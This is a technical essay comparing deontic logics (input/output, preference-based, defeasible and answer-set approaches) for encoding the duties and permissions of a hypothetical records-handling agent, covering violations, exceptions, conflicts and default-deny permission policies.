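Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the definitions. Let N be the set of norms and A the set of facts. Cn(A) contains everything that follows from A in propositional logic, and N(A) contains x whenever (a, x) is in N and a is in A. The simplest operation is then:

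- Simple output: out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))).

This can be read from the inside outwards as a procedure in which the engine draws the consequences of the facts, collects the duties whose conditions are among those consequences, and adds whatever follows from those duties. If the agent has no relevant facts, only (⊤, k) applies, and the output is k with its consequences. If the agent has confirmed that the record is inside, the input is k and the output contains k and ¬b.

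Reusable output lets one duty trigger another, as deontic detachment does:

- Reusable output: out₃(N, A) is the intersection of the sets Cn(N(B)), for every B that contains A, contains all its own consequences, and contains N(B).

The engine treats each duty as if it were a fact and runs the norms again until nothing new appears. With no relevant facts, it derives k and then uses k to trigger (k, ¬b), so the output contains both k and ¬b. The agent thus has a duty to send no notice even before it has checked where the record is.

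Whether one duty should trigger another is disputed. Pigozzi and van der Torre report an example from Makinson that counts against it. John owes Peter $1000, and if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. Nobody would conclude from John's duty to pay that Peter must give him a receipt now.

Two further operations add reasoning by cases to simple and reusable output. Suppose that deleting a record (d) and archiving it (a) each require a register entry, and the agent knows that someone did one or the other, but not which. Simple output produces no duty, because neither d nor a follows from d ∨ a. The two further operations produce the duty to make the entry.

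The leak can now serve as the input ¬k. With simple output, (⊤, k) and (¬k, b) apply, so the output contains k, b and therefore k ∧ b. With reusable output, the duty k becomes an input alongside the fact ¬k. Everything follows from that contradiction, so all three norms apply and the output contains both b and ¬b. It therefore contains every sentence, including d, the deletion of a closed record. Steen reports the same result for Chisholm's example.

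Makinson and van der Torre added constraints in 2001 to deal with such cases. In constrained output, the output must be consistent with a given set of sentences C. The engine finds every subset of N whose output meets this constraint but would violate it if any discarded norm were restored. When there are several such subsets, skeptical output keeps only what all of them produce, and credulous output keeps whatever at least one of them produces.

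After a leak, let C be the fact ¬k. Any subset that contains (⊤, k) produces k and is ruled out. The largest remaining subset consists of (k, ¬b) and (¬k, b). Only (¬k, b) applies, so the output is b and its consequences.

| Operation | Output for ¬k without a constraint | Output for ¬k when it must be consistent with ¬k |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | k and b, hence k ∧ b | b |
| Reusable | every sentence | b |

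The designer has to put the facts into C. If C is empty, the output need only be free of contradictions, so simple output still contains k ∧ b. Reusable output becomes consistent if the engine discards any one of the three norms, and the three results have only k ∨ b in common. A skeptical agent would then have a duty to keep the record in or send a notice, but no duty to send one.

Simple and reusable output give different results for the mistaken notice, where b is both the fact and the constraint. With simple output, only (⊤, k) applies, and the agent must still protect the record. With reusable output, k triggers (k, ¬b), which contradicts the constraint, so the engine must drop a norm. Dropping (k, ¬b) leaves the duty k, while dropping (⊤, k) leaves no duty at all. Skeptical output then contains only tautologies, so one unnecessary notice would cancel the agent's duty to protect the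 record. With these rules, simple output with a constraint is therefore the safer choice.

Steen notes that constrained output omits duties that the facts already violate, although those duties remain in force in principle. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. Once the duty disappears, an engine can no longer represent the violation, and nothing prompts the agent to put things right. The records agent can work around this simply, because the norm (⊤, k) is still in N. Its engine can also calculate unconstrained simple output, compare it with the facts, and log a breach when it finds the duty k beside the fact ¬k.

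Neither family passes the Ross test, because m ∨ d is true in all the best worlds whenever m is, and output is also closed under logical consequence. Steen's program reduces the harm by calculating a finite list from which every duty in the output follows, rather than only checking whether a given sentence is a duty. An engine that passes this whole list to another agent will not pass on m ∨ d without m.

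### The pragmatic oddity and its repairs

The combined duty k ∧ b in the table is the pragmatic oddity that SDL also produced. According to Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen's *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot pointed it out in a system that Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn had designed for duties after violations. In every ideal alternative the system allowed, the man goes to help his neighbours and ought to tell them so, but does not tell them.

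Whether k ∧ b is odd depends on whether the agent can undo the leak. If it has put a file in the wrong shared folder, the company may want it to move the file back and tell the customer. If it has emailed the file to a stranger, it can no longer achieve k, and a duty to achieve k ∧ b can only mislead the program that tries to carry it out. Constrained output can reflect this difference if the designer puts into C only the facts that the agent can no longer change. For the misplaced file, C is then empty and simple output gives k and b. For the emailed file, C contains ¬k and the output is b.

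Preference-based logics avoid the oddity because the two duties have different conditions, so O(k|⊤) and O(b|¬k) do not combine into O(k ∧ b). Nor can k ∧ b be obligatory given ¬k, since it is false in every ¬k-world.

Another repair uses two operators, O₁ for primary duties and O₂ for duties after a violation. The leak then gives O₁k and O₂b, and no rule combines them. Pigozzi and van der Torre object that the same duty can be primary in one rulebook and secondary in another, depending on the other rules. A duty that arises when the agent neglects a secondary duty would also need an O₃, and so on.

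*Models of the Chisholm set* instead makes the secondary duty depend on whether the violation is settled. In its example, a house with a dog ought to have a warning sign or, if it has no sign, a fence. The owner actually has to build the fence only when it is settled that the dog will stay and the sign will be missing.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic along these lines. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, describe it as immune to the paradoxes about duties after violations. Each world has a set of actual versions, roughly the ways things can still go, and a larger set of potential versions. Actual obligations depend on the actual versions and primary obligations on the potential ones, and it must be possible to violate either kind. Once a leak is irreversible, ¬k is true in every actual version, but k is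 still true in some potential ones, so the keep-in rule gives a primary obligation that k. If the agent can still either send the notice or not, the notice rule gives an actual obligation that b. The two obligations have different operators, so an obligation that k ∧ b does not follow.

The mistaken notice causes trouble here as well. Two of the conditions that Benzmüller and colleagues list are enough to derive a conflict:

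1. The no-notice rule, O(¬b|k), yields a general duty not to have both k and b.
2. A duty carries over to any narrower situation in which the agent can still fulfil it. Once the notice has gone out, the only way to avoid having both is ¬k, so O(¬k|b) holds.
3. The keep-in duty carries over in the same way, so O(k|b) holds too.

If the agent could still release the record, it now has an actual obligation to withhold it and another to release it. Kjos-Hanssen (2020) makes a related criticism of the original conditions in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*. He shows that the condition behind step 2 conflicts with the others, asks why breaking one duty should create another about an unrelated matter, and proposes a resolution. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a revised version of the logic that Carmo and Jones published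 in 2022. A designer who wants this logic should start from the revision and test it on the mistaken notice.

### Comparing the two families

| | Preference-based logic | Input/output logic |
|---|---|---|
| Factual detachment | Fails; the agent asks what is obligatory given its facts | Built into the output operations, though a constraint may remove the norm |
| Strengthening of conditions | Fails in general; G allows it for permitted conditions | Holds without a constraint; may fail with one |
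| Norms inside norms | Part of the language, but with little effect | Not part of the language |
| Complexity | coNP-complete for E, F, F+(CM) and G | coNP-complete without a constraint; second level of the polynomial hierarchy with one |

Nesting matters when one rule determines whether another is in force. Suppose the company wants to say that if a customer lives in a certain country, it ought to be the case that the notice rule applies. Åqvist's language can express this by putting one O inside another. But *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2017) shows that in G a conditional duty is true at every world of a model or at none. The notice rule therefore cannot hold in worlds where the customer lives in that country and fail in the others, and the outer condition makes no difference as long as it can be true. Input/output logic has no such formula, because both members of a pair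 are sentences of propositional logic. In either family, the designer has to move the country into the notice rule's own condition, so that the company must send a notice if the record gets out and the customer lives there.

Rozplokhas proves that deciding whether a formula is a theorem is coNP-complete in all four of Åqvist's logics, which settled an open question about F. In the worst case, the problem is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is a tautology, but programs for such problems (SAT solvers) are often fast in practice. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) shows that deciding whether a sentence belongs to the output of any of the four original input/output operations has the same complexity.

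Constraints make the problem harder. Steen cites a result by Xin Sun and Livio Robaldo that credulous and skeptical output are complete for the two classes at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. As far as anyone knows, such problems would stay hard even for a program that could settle any propositional question in one step, because it would still have to search through subsets of norms. The records agent's six rules have only 64 subsets, so the search takes negligible time, but it could be slow for a large legal code. DAPRECO, a knowledge base that encodes much of the European Union's data protection regulation, uses a variant of input/output logic.

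A ranking suits a planning agent, which has to compare imperfect courses of action and choose the least bad. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande use conditional duties to rank the situations an agent could reach. Their example is a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase but, if it has to move the vase, ought to do so gently. Their method compiles the duties into an ordinary description of actions and their effects, so an existing planner can follow them without a separate deontic reasoner.

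Input/output logic is better suited to an agent with a written rulebook that people amend, and whose duties must be traceable to particular rules. Pigozzi and van der Torre argue for this approach on principle, holding that norms belong at the centre of deontic semantics rather than ideality or preference. Steen's division of labour fits the records agent well, since the agent lists its duties when it meets a new situation and then checks each proposed action against them. Farjami (2024), in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, recommends input/output logic for its clarity about connected or conflicting norms, but argues that an AI system also needs preferences to handle uncertainty about what is valuable. He presents his framework as groundwork and leaves experiments with machines to later research.

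The choice between the two families may become less sharp. In 2014 the philosopher John Horty listed combining their strengths as an open problem. Parent offers his calculated ranking as a step towards that combination, and translates the ranking's deontic part into constrained input/output logic.

For the records agent, simple output constrained by the facts the agent cannot change gives the right answer after a leak and after a mistaken notice, and it preserves the duty to send the monthly report in both cases. It does not yet distinguish a leak from a lawful disclosure. When a record leaves the company under a court order, the engine discards (⊤, k) as it does after a leak, and the check against unconstrained output wrongly logs a breach.

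## Handling exceptions and conflicting rules

The records agent's duty to keep the record inside should lapse while a court order is in force and return if the court withdraws the order. SDL cannot reproduce this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If Ok follows from the company's rules, it also follows from those rules together with c. If the rule is rewritten as ¬c → Ok, the agent can use it to derive the duty only after ruling out an order.

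*A logic for default deontic reasoning* takes an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which one ought to return what one has borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. A borrower concludes that he should return the weapon without first checking that the owner is sane, and gives up that conclusion if he learns of the madness. Logics that allow both steps are nonmonotonic.

### Defeasible deontic logic

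Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, extend an existing nonmonotonic logic to duties and permissions. Defeasible logic, their starting point, has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. An example is that a record sent to an outside address has left the company.
- A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a contrary rule blocks it.
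- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot support one. For instance, a defeater can release premium customers who place special orders from the duty to pay within seven days, without giving them any other duty.

A superiority relation ranks particular rules against each other. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) describes it as a local priority and requires it to be free of cycles. Governatori and colleagues leave strict rules out of their formal system for simplicity. They write ⇒O for a defeasible rule that imposes a duty and ⇒P for one that grants a permission. The records agent's rules then look like this:

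- keep: ⇒O k
- court: c ⇒P ¬k
- no-notice: k ⇒O ¬b
- notice: Ok, ¬k ⇒O b
- report: ⇒O m
- ranking: court > keep

The notice rule now has two conditions, that the agent had a duty to keep the record in and that the record got out. The engine proves a duty Oq, where q is a letter or its negation, in four steps:

1. If Oq is already among the facts, it is proved.
2. Otherwise, the engine checks that the facts do not include O¬q, ¬Oq or P¬q.
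3. It looks for an obligation rule for q whose conditions all hold. A factual condition holds if it is among the facts, and a condition such as Ok holds if the engine has proved it.
4. It examines every rule for ¬q, including permissions and defeaters. Each must either have a condition that fails or rank below some rule for q whose conditions hold. Only an obligation rule can outrank a permission or a defeater at this step.

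The procedure for a permission Pq is similar, except that it needs a permission rule for q, and only obligation rules for ¬q count against it.

The rule keep has no conditions, so it applies. Before a court order, c is not among the facts, so court, the only rule for ¬k, does not apply and the engine proves Ok. Once c is a fact, court applies. No obligation rule outranks it, so the proof of Ok fails at step 4. The engine can now prove P¬k, because the only rule against it is keep, which ranks below court.

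| Situation | Facts | Conclusions about the record and the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Record inside, no order | k | Ok, O¬b |
| Leak, no order | ¬k | Ok, Ob |
| Order arrives, record still inside | k, c | P¬k, O¬b |
| Record sent to the court | ¬k, c | P¬k |

The duty Om holds in every row. The engine logs a breach when it finds Ok beside ¬k, which happens only after the leak. This solves the problem constrained input/output logic left open, since a lawful disclosure no longer looks like a leak. However, k does not record where a file went, so if a file leaks to a stranger while an order is in force, the agent treats the leak as lawful. The designer needs a separate letter for disclosure to the court.

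Without the ranking, the engine would still fail to prove Ok once the order arrived, but it would also fail to prove P¬k, so sending the record would be neither forbidden nor explicitly permitted. Statutes often supply both the exception and its priority. Governatori and colleagues translate a section of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 that forbids anyone without a licence to engage in credit activities. Like the records agent's rules, their translation has a general prohibition and a higher-ranked permission, in this case for licence holders.

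They also offer a shorter way to write duties that arise after a violation. The rule ⇒O k ⊗ b makes k obligatory and, if the agent violates that duty, makes b obligatory. This suits contracts, where a customer who misses a payment deadline but pays the agreed interest has still complied. Separate rules for the deadline and the interest would count the late payment as a violation. The approach works less well for leaks, because giving notice does not make a leak acceptable. Their definition also activates b whenever k is absent from the facts, so an agent that has not yet checked where the record is would have a duty to announce a breach.

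Governatori and colleagues prove that their algorithm for this logic finds every duty and permission in time proportional to the size of the theory, which is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of letters or their negations in them. Each time the algorithm settles a sentence, it deletes that sentence from the rules, so the deletions cannot outnumber the occurrences. The method builds on Maher's algorithm for defeasible logic without duties, from *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*. Rules with variables, such as "for every record x", can take far longer to process. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) shows that a related logic takes linear time on propositional theories but exponential time on arbitrary ones. The records agent can avoid this by making one copy of its rules for each record.

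The logic needs less computation partly because its language is restricted. A rule cannot have m ∨ d or k ∧ b as the content of a duty, so the logic cannot state the unwanted conclusions in the Ross and oddity tests and therefore passes both. Constrained input/output logic does not have this restriction and needs more computation.

### Three other ways to withdraw a duty

A default is a rule of the form "if B, then D, as long as nothing proves that C is false". *A logic for default deontic reasoning* treats norms similarly and gives each norm its own list of constraints, whereas constrained input/output logic applies one set to all norms. The paper's proofs use sequents, which are statements that if everything on the left holds, then something on the right does. Each sequent has two control sets, one of formulas that must follow from the premises and one of formulas that must not. In the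 paper's example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin unless it is night. Adding "it is night" to the set of formulas that must not follow is enough to express the exception.

For the records agent, the designer would add c to that set for the keep-in rule. Until an order arrives, the derivation of the duty k is a proof. Afterwards, the same steps still lead to k but fail the check on c, and the paper calls the result a "paraproof". An auditor could see which constraint failed and where. The drawback is that issuing the court-order rule cannot cancel the keep-in duty by itself. The paper proves that any set of duties and permissions the agent could accept before the company issues a norm is contained in a set it could accept afterwards, so the designer must also edit the keep-in rule's constraints.

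In Parent's semantics, a new rule can cancel an old duty without any such edit. A rule overrides another if their duties are incompatible and its condition is more specific, unless meeting that condition already violates the other rule. This exception prevents a duty that arises from a violation from overriding the duty that was violated. In Forrester's example, the rule "if you kill, do it gently" therefore does not override the rule against killing.

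Parent leaves permissive exceptions for future work, so the court-order rule has to be written as a duty, O(¬k|c). The agent must then hand over a record even when the court has only allowed it to. In the older ranking logics, this duty also has an unwanted consequence. If the agent keeps the record in all the best worlds, but hands it over in all the best of the worlds with a court order, then no best world contains a court order. It follows that there ought to be no court order, O¬c. The logician John Horty made this objection using an etiquette rule against eating with one's fingers, which has an exception for asparagus. Under the older semantics, the rule and its exception imply that nobody ought to serve asparagus.

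Parent's remedy ranks worlds in two ways, by ideality and by normality. In the ideality ranking, a world does not violate keep-in if a rule that overrides it applies there. Handing over a record under a court order is then as good as keeping it in when there is no order, so O¬c no longer follows. But this change alone would also remove the general duty Ok, since some worlds where the record goes out are now as good as any where it stays in. The normality ranking preserves Ok. The designer adds that normally there is no court order, and the semantics evaluates Ok only at the most normal worlds where the record stays in or goes out. The notice rule needs its own exception, because O(b|¬k) extends to lawful disclosures unless a more specific rule excludes them.

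*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming, in which each solution to a program, called an answer set, represents a possible world. The language has two negations: `not p` means that there is no proof of p, and `-p` means that p is explicitly false. A duty becomes a constraint that eliminates worlds but never adds a conclusion. The keep-in rule with its exception is `:- not k, not c`, which excludes every world that contains neither k nor c. Before the order, only worlds where the record stays in remain. After the order, the constraint has no effect, and the agent may keep the record in or not.

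A designer should avoid Gupta and colleagues' translation of permission, which excludes worlds where the permitted thing is explicitly false. Applied to the court-order rule, it would rule out withholding the record, making the permission close to a duty. Violations also need care because Gupta and colleagues drop a duty once someone has violated it, though their programs can still record the violation. In a story about a borrowed car due back by noon, the program's output shows that the borrower failed to return it on time because he was ill. Giving leaks and lawful disclosures separate names would keep them distinct in the records agent's output.

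### Conflicts that no priority settles

Suppose again that the legal department orders a breach notice, the police forbid it, and nobody has ranked the two orders. All four approaches avoid the deontic explosion that makes SDL useless here, but the operator sees a different result in each.

In defeasible deontic logic, each order blocks the other. The engine proves neither Ob nor O¬b, so both sending the notice and not sending it are weakly permitted. Governatori and colleagues describe the same result for a park where one rule bans vehicles and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. The failure is silent, because the list of duties looks the same as if nobody had mentioned a notice. An agent that sends nothing has in effect obeyed the police, so the outcome is not neutral. The engine could easily report the conflict, because it has already found two applicable rules that contradict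 each other.

Default reasoning produces two sets of duties, one containing b and the other ¬b. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* adopts a credulous reading, which accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one set. It argues that a skeptical reading would discard viable obligations too early. Under the credulous reading, an operator who asks whether the agent must send the notice and whether it must not send it gets yes to both questions. If the engine acts on whichever set it computes first, the agent's behaviour may depend on the order of the rules in a file.

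In Parent's semantics, Ob and O¬b are both true because neither order is more specific than the other, and no arbitrary duty follows from them. The conflict is visible on the list, but the engine still needs a check that stops the agent when such a pair appears.

In answer set programming, the result of a conflict depends on how the designer writes the orders. If one plain constraint requires b and another requires `-b`, no possible world satisfies both, so the program has no solution. This failure may also halt unrelated work, such as the monthly report. Gupta and colleagues encode Sartre's dilemma, in which a man ought to join the French Resistance and also ought to stay with his aged mother, by writing each duty as an exception to the other. Their program returns two worlds, one for each choice. But a designer can write the rules this way only after noticing the conflict and deciding that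 either choice is acceptable.

| Approach | Result for the two orders | Failure the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | No duty either way | No notice and no warning |
| Default deontic reasoning | Two alternative sets of duties | Contradictory answers, or an arbitrary choice |
| Two-tiered preference semantics | Both duties hold | A visible conflict that the agent cannot resolve |
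| Answer set programming, plain constraints | No possible world | The program finds no solution |
| Answer set programming, mutual exceptions | Two possible worlds | A choice between them that the rules do not make |

### Where the priorities come from

The ranking court > keep settles a conflict only because somebody has already decided that a court's authority outweighs the company's confidentiality rule. One can object that the hard moral or legal judgment is therefore made outside the logic, which merely applies it. An example from Governatori and colleagues supports this objection. Italy's constitution guarantees equality before the law, but one can read it as permitting measures that favour disadvantaged groups. When a public employer can apply only one of two such measures, for women or for disabled people, Governatori and colleagues suggest balancing the options on the facts of the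 case and writing the result into a rule as an ordered list of permissions. A person has to do this balancing before the logic can store the order.

A designer who avoids ranking the rules still has to decide which one prevails when they conflict. *Representation results for defeasible logic* shows that the ranking, called the superiority relation, adds nothing to what defeasible logic can express, because a mechanical transformation can replace it with additional rules. Without a ranking, the designer's decisions are contained in the rules themselves, where they are harder to find. A separate ranking lets the company's lawyers inspect and change a decision without rewriting the rules it affects.

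Parent's approach avoids some of this manual work, since specificity can be computed from the rules. But the more specific rule should not always take precedence. A sales manager might tell the agent to send the records of northern customers to a partner firm. This instruction would override the keep-in rule because it is more specific, even though the manager has less authority than the company. Parent leaves priorities based on the strength of obligations to future work.

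The objection is strongest for conflicts that nobody foresaw, because a ranking does not cover them. The records agent's engine should show a person the two orders about the notice before a deadline passes. The company can then add that person's decision to the ranking if it wants the decision to apply to later cases.

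## Stating what the agent may do

Ranking the rules settles what the agent must do when two of them conflict, but it gives no guidance on actions that none of them covers, such as editing a customer's record. Let e stand for "the agent edits the record". The company didn't consider edits when it wrote its six rules about leaks, notices, court orders, closed records and reports, but an agent with write access to the database could overwrite a bank account number.

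In SDL, the rules don't settle whether e is permitted. Pe means ¬O¬e, and in some models of the rules an ideal world contains an edit, while in others none does, so neither Pe nor O¬e follows. But an engine has to answer yes or no, and the definition of P suggests an easy method. The engine searches for a prohibition and, if it finds none, treats the action as permitted. Under this default-allow policy, the agent may do anything that whoever wrote the rules forgot to prohibit. Under a default-deny policy, the agent must instead find a permission before it acts, either one the company stated or one the engine can derive from what the company stated.

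| Action | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a closed record | Yes | Yes, if the closed-record rule covers archiving by itself |
| Send the monthly report | Yes | Yes, because it is a duty |
| Send a record out without a court order | No | No |
| Edit a customer's record | Yes | No |
| Open the records to compile the report | Yes | No |

Default-deny stops the agent from overwriting the account number, but also from correcting a misspelt name. It can also stop the agent from fulfilling its duties. A duty to send the report permits whatever logically follows from sending it, but no logic of duties will derive permission for practical steps towards it, such as opening the records, so the designer has to list them. Default-deny does the most harm in an emergency. If the agent has leaked a file through a public link and no rule covers revoking links, the file stays public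 until somebody grants permission.

In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues design a logic for agents that work under default-deny. Their example is a robot that may cross an intersection when the light is green, and may also cross when the light is either green or flashing orange and no vehicle is approaching from the right. If the robot knows only that the light is flashing orange, it has no permission to cross, so it waits even if the road is empty.

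With default-deny, a gap in the rules leads to a refused request, which the company can log and fix by adding a permission. With default-allow, the company learns of the gap after the agent has acted. Default-deny is therefore the better starting point for an agent that can destroy or disclose records, provided the designer lists the harmless actions and the emergency ones in advance.

### Weak, strong and derived permission

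Input/output logic, which computes duties from pairs of conditions and contents, makes the two defaults precise. Let N be the set of pairs that impose duties, L the set of pairs that grant permissions, and A the facts. The definitions come from Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, and from Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*:

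- Weak permission: x is weakly permitted if ¬x is not in out(N, A).
- Strong permission: x is strongly permitted if x is in out(N ∪ Q, A), where Q is empty or contains a single pair from L.

A strong permission is explicit if L contains a pair (a, x) whose condition a follows from the facts, and derived otherwise. A default-allow engine checks for weak permission, while a default-deny engine checks for strong permission.

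For the records agent, L contains (⊤, d), (⊤, a) and (c, ¬k). The first two pairs explicitly permit deleting and archiving. Combining (⊤, a) with the duties gives a derived permission to archive the record while keeping it inside. Since Q contains at most one pair, the agent has no strong permission to delete and archive the same record. Olszewski and colleagues defend this restriction with a case in which Alice may drink and may drive, but may not drink and drive.

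Under weak permission, the less an agent has found out, the more it may do, which makes default-allow riskier than it first appears. Makinson and van der Torre show that whatever is weakly permitted given some facts is also weakly permitted given fewer facts. With simple output, for example, an agent that has not checked where the record is may send a breach notice, because nothing yet forbids it. Once the agent confirms that the record is inside, the no-notice rule applies and the agent loses that permission.

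The choice of logic also matters because an operation that derives fewer duties leaves more things weakly permitted, as Olszewski and colleagues point out. Reusable output forbids the notice even before the agent has checked. Constrained output drops the keep-in duty after a leak, so an engine that used it to determine permissions would find the leak permitted. Such an engine should test for weak permission with unconstrained simple output.

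Strong permission causes a serious problem when it conflicts with a duty. When a court order arrives, the keep-in rule produces k and the permission (c, ¬k) produces ¬k. Because the output is closed under classical consequence, this contradiction makes it contain every sentence. A default-deny engine would then permit the agent to edit, delete or publish anything. *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* avoids this by giving permissions priority over duties. It removes only as many duties as the permission requires, in this case the keep-in rule while the order is in force.

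Olszewski and colleagues study a different remedy, a consistency check inside the output operation that prevents k and ¬k from ever combining. They also define a duty with exceptions, which holds only if no strong permission contradicts it. Under this definition, the agent's duty to keep the record lapses when the court order arrives, without an explicit ranking.

Some permissions also apply only as a whole. In an example that Olszewski and colleagues adapt from Fred Feldman, a patient may take two medicines together, but the first is unsafe without the second. An operation closed under consequence would derive a permission to take the first alone. It would also turn permission to export a record in encrypted form into permission to export it. Versions of input/output logic whose output is not closed under consequence block this inference.

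### Permission bases

Ciabattoni and colleagues derive permissions from a ranking of worlds, which they compute from a list of explicit permissions called the permission base. Their formula △α is true if the sentence α is itself on the list. This does not extend to the logical consequences of α, so △a does not imply △(a ∨ b), and Ross's paradox does not arise for explicit permissions.

One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance that the other satisfies. A sentence φ is implicitly permitted given ψ, written P(φ|ψ), if φ holds in at least one of the best states where ψ is true. Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that an allowance generates an implicit permission under any condition compatible with it. If △α holds and φ ∧ α is possible, then P(α|φ) holds. The proof starts from a state where φ and α are both true. Because the base is finite, one of the best states where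 φ is true is at least as good as this one. That best state therefore satisfies every allowance the first one satisfies, including α.

Prohibitions and duties come from what the allowances fail to support:

- φ is defeasibly forbidden given ψ if P(¬φ|ψ) follows from the designer's assumptions and P(φ|ψ) does not.
- φ is defeasibly obligatory given ψ if ¬φ is defeasibly forbidden given ψ.
- φ is tacitly permitted given ψ if it is not defeasibly forbidden.

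The records agent's allowances entail neither P(e|⊤) nor P(¬e|⊤) for edits, because the assumptions leave open whether the base also contains e or ¬e. Edits are therefore only tacitly permitted. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act on a tacit permission alone.

The court-order rule shows how duties emerge. Put two allowances in the base, k and c → ¬k, and compare the four kinds of state:

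| State | Satisfies k | Satisfies c → ¬k |
|---|---|---|
| Record in, no order | Yes | Yes |
| Record in, order | Yes | No |
| Record out, order | No | Yes |
| Record out, no order | No | Yes |

Suppose the designer assumes only that a record can be kept (k) and that it can be handed over under a court order (c). P(k|⊤) follows but P(¬k|⊤) does not, so the agent has a general duty to keep the record. Under an order, P(¬k|c) follows but P(k|c) does not, so the agent must hand the record over, even though the court only permitted it to. The designer can fix this by also assuming that a record can be kept under an order. P(k|c) then follows too, so the agent may do either.

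A permission turns into a duty in this way whenever the designer leaves out the alternative. In an example from Ciabattoni and colleagues, a base containing only p makes p obligatory, and adding ¬p removes the duty. A company that allows archiving must therefore also allow not archiving, or the agent will have a duty to archive.

They also claim to solve the asparagus problem, in which an exception to a rule makes the exceptional circumstances themselves forbidden. The solution depends on leaving out the ordinary possibility that a record stays in when there is no court order. If the designer adds it, that state satisfies both allowances, while any state with an order satisfies at most one. P(¬c|⊤) then follows and P(c|⊤) does not, so a court order is forbidden. Adding c to the base as a further allowance removes the prohibition, but it also makes P(¬k|⊤) true, so the duty to keep the record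 in holds only given that there is no order. Parent's second ranking, by normality, handles the same problem without giving up the general duty.

The method also takes more computation than F+(CM), the ranking logic it extends. Deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete, compared with coNP-complete for F+(CM). Ciabattoni and colleagues translate the problem into quantified Boolean formulas, for which solvers exist.

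### Free choice

A default-deny agent needs permissions it can use, but SDL does not derive Pd or Pa from P(d ∨ a). People readily make this inference, known as free choice, and *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) finds no clear consensus on how to account for it. If free choice is added to SDL as an axiom, everything is permitted once anything is. Even half of the axiom, P(p ∨ q) → Pp, is enough to cause this, because SDL derives P(q ∨ p) from Pp, and the new axiom then gives Pq.

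Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, trace the problem to the first of these steps, which relies on the rule that whatever follows from something permitted is permitted. The problem arises even without D or the definition of P as ¬O¬, so weakening SDL elsewhere does not help. A logician who wants some form of free choice must give up either that rule or classical "or".

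Giving up the rule is not enough if logically equivalent sentences remain interchangeable. The sentence a is equivalent to (a ∧ ¬k) ∨ (a ∧ k), so the new axiom still lets us derive P(a ∧ ¬k) from Pa. Permission to archive a file then implies permission to archive it while sending the record out of the company.

Governatori and Rotolo therefore restrict free choice. They argue that it is too strong anyway, because at a formal dinner a guest may eat or talk but must not talk while eating. They separate strong permission, Pₛ, from weak permission, P𝓌, and adopt two guarded principles:

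- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ O¬p) → Pₛq
- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ P𝓌p ∧ P𝓌q) → (Pₛp ∧ Pₛq)

If nothing forbids deleting or archiving a closed record, the second principle gives the agent a strong permission for each. If a legal hold forbids deletion, the first principle leaves the agent permission only to archive. Under these principles, strong permission can no longer mean the absence of a prohibition, because the second principle would then be a tautology.

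Another drawback depends on the version of the logic. Of the six systems that Governatori and Rotolo define, two keep the rule that whatever follows from something strongly permitted is strongly permitted. In those two, Pₛa yields Pₛ(a ∨ e), and if edits are weakly permitted, the second principle yields Pₛe. One explicit permission then makes every weak permission strong, and default-deny becomes default-allow. The other four systems drop the rule for both permissions and duties, so the keep-in duty no longer rules out a weak permission for a ∧ ¬k, which the second principle can turn into a strong one. A designer who picks one of these four must make the engine check every part of a combined action against the agent's duties. Even in these four, a strong permission for a tautology would make every weak permission strong, so Governatori and Rotolo suggest an axiom that excludes it.

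A second repair changes what a permission means. In 1979 Johan van Benthem defined strong permission so that φ is permitted if, necessarily, all normative demands are met whenever φ is true. Free choice is then valid, because if every world where d ∨ a is true is free of violations, so is every world where d is true. The explosion does not occur, because a permission for d does not require worlds where some other sentence q is true and d is false to be free of violations.

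This definition rules out almost all ordinary permissions. It permits the agent to archive only if every possible way of archiving is free of violations. Archiving while leaking a record involves a violation, so archiving is not permitted. The designer would have to describe the permitted action so fully that no violation could accompany it.

With a permission base, free choice can instead be a condition on the list the designer writes. If the list contains d ∨ a, it must also contain d and a as separate entries. Ciabattoni and colleagues show that the explosion does not follow, because the condition applies only to sentences on the list. Free choice is then lost for derived permissions, so an implicit permission for d ∨ a does not let the agent choose between d and a.

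The separate pairs (⊤, d) and (⊤, a) are enough for the records agent. Free choice matters more for an engine that receives disjunctive permissions from an outside source, such as a program that translates policies into logic.

### Permission to ensure and permission to leave possible

The permissions discussed so far apply to sentences such as k, as if the agent alone decided whether they came true. When other agents also act, an action may guarantee an outcome or only leave it possible. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) distinguishes these two cases. An action ensures φ if φ is true in every state that could follow, and admits of φ if φ is true in at least one of them. In a deterministic system with a single agent, an action ensures φ exactly when it admits of φ.

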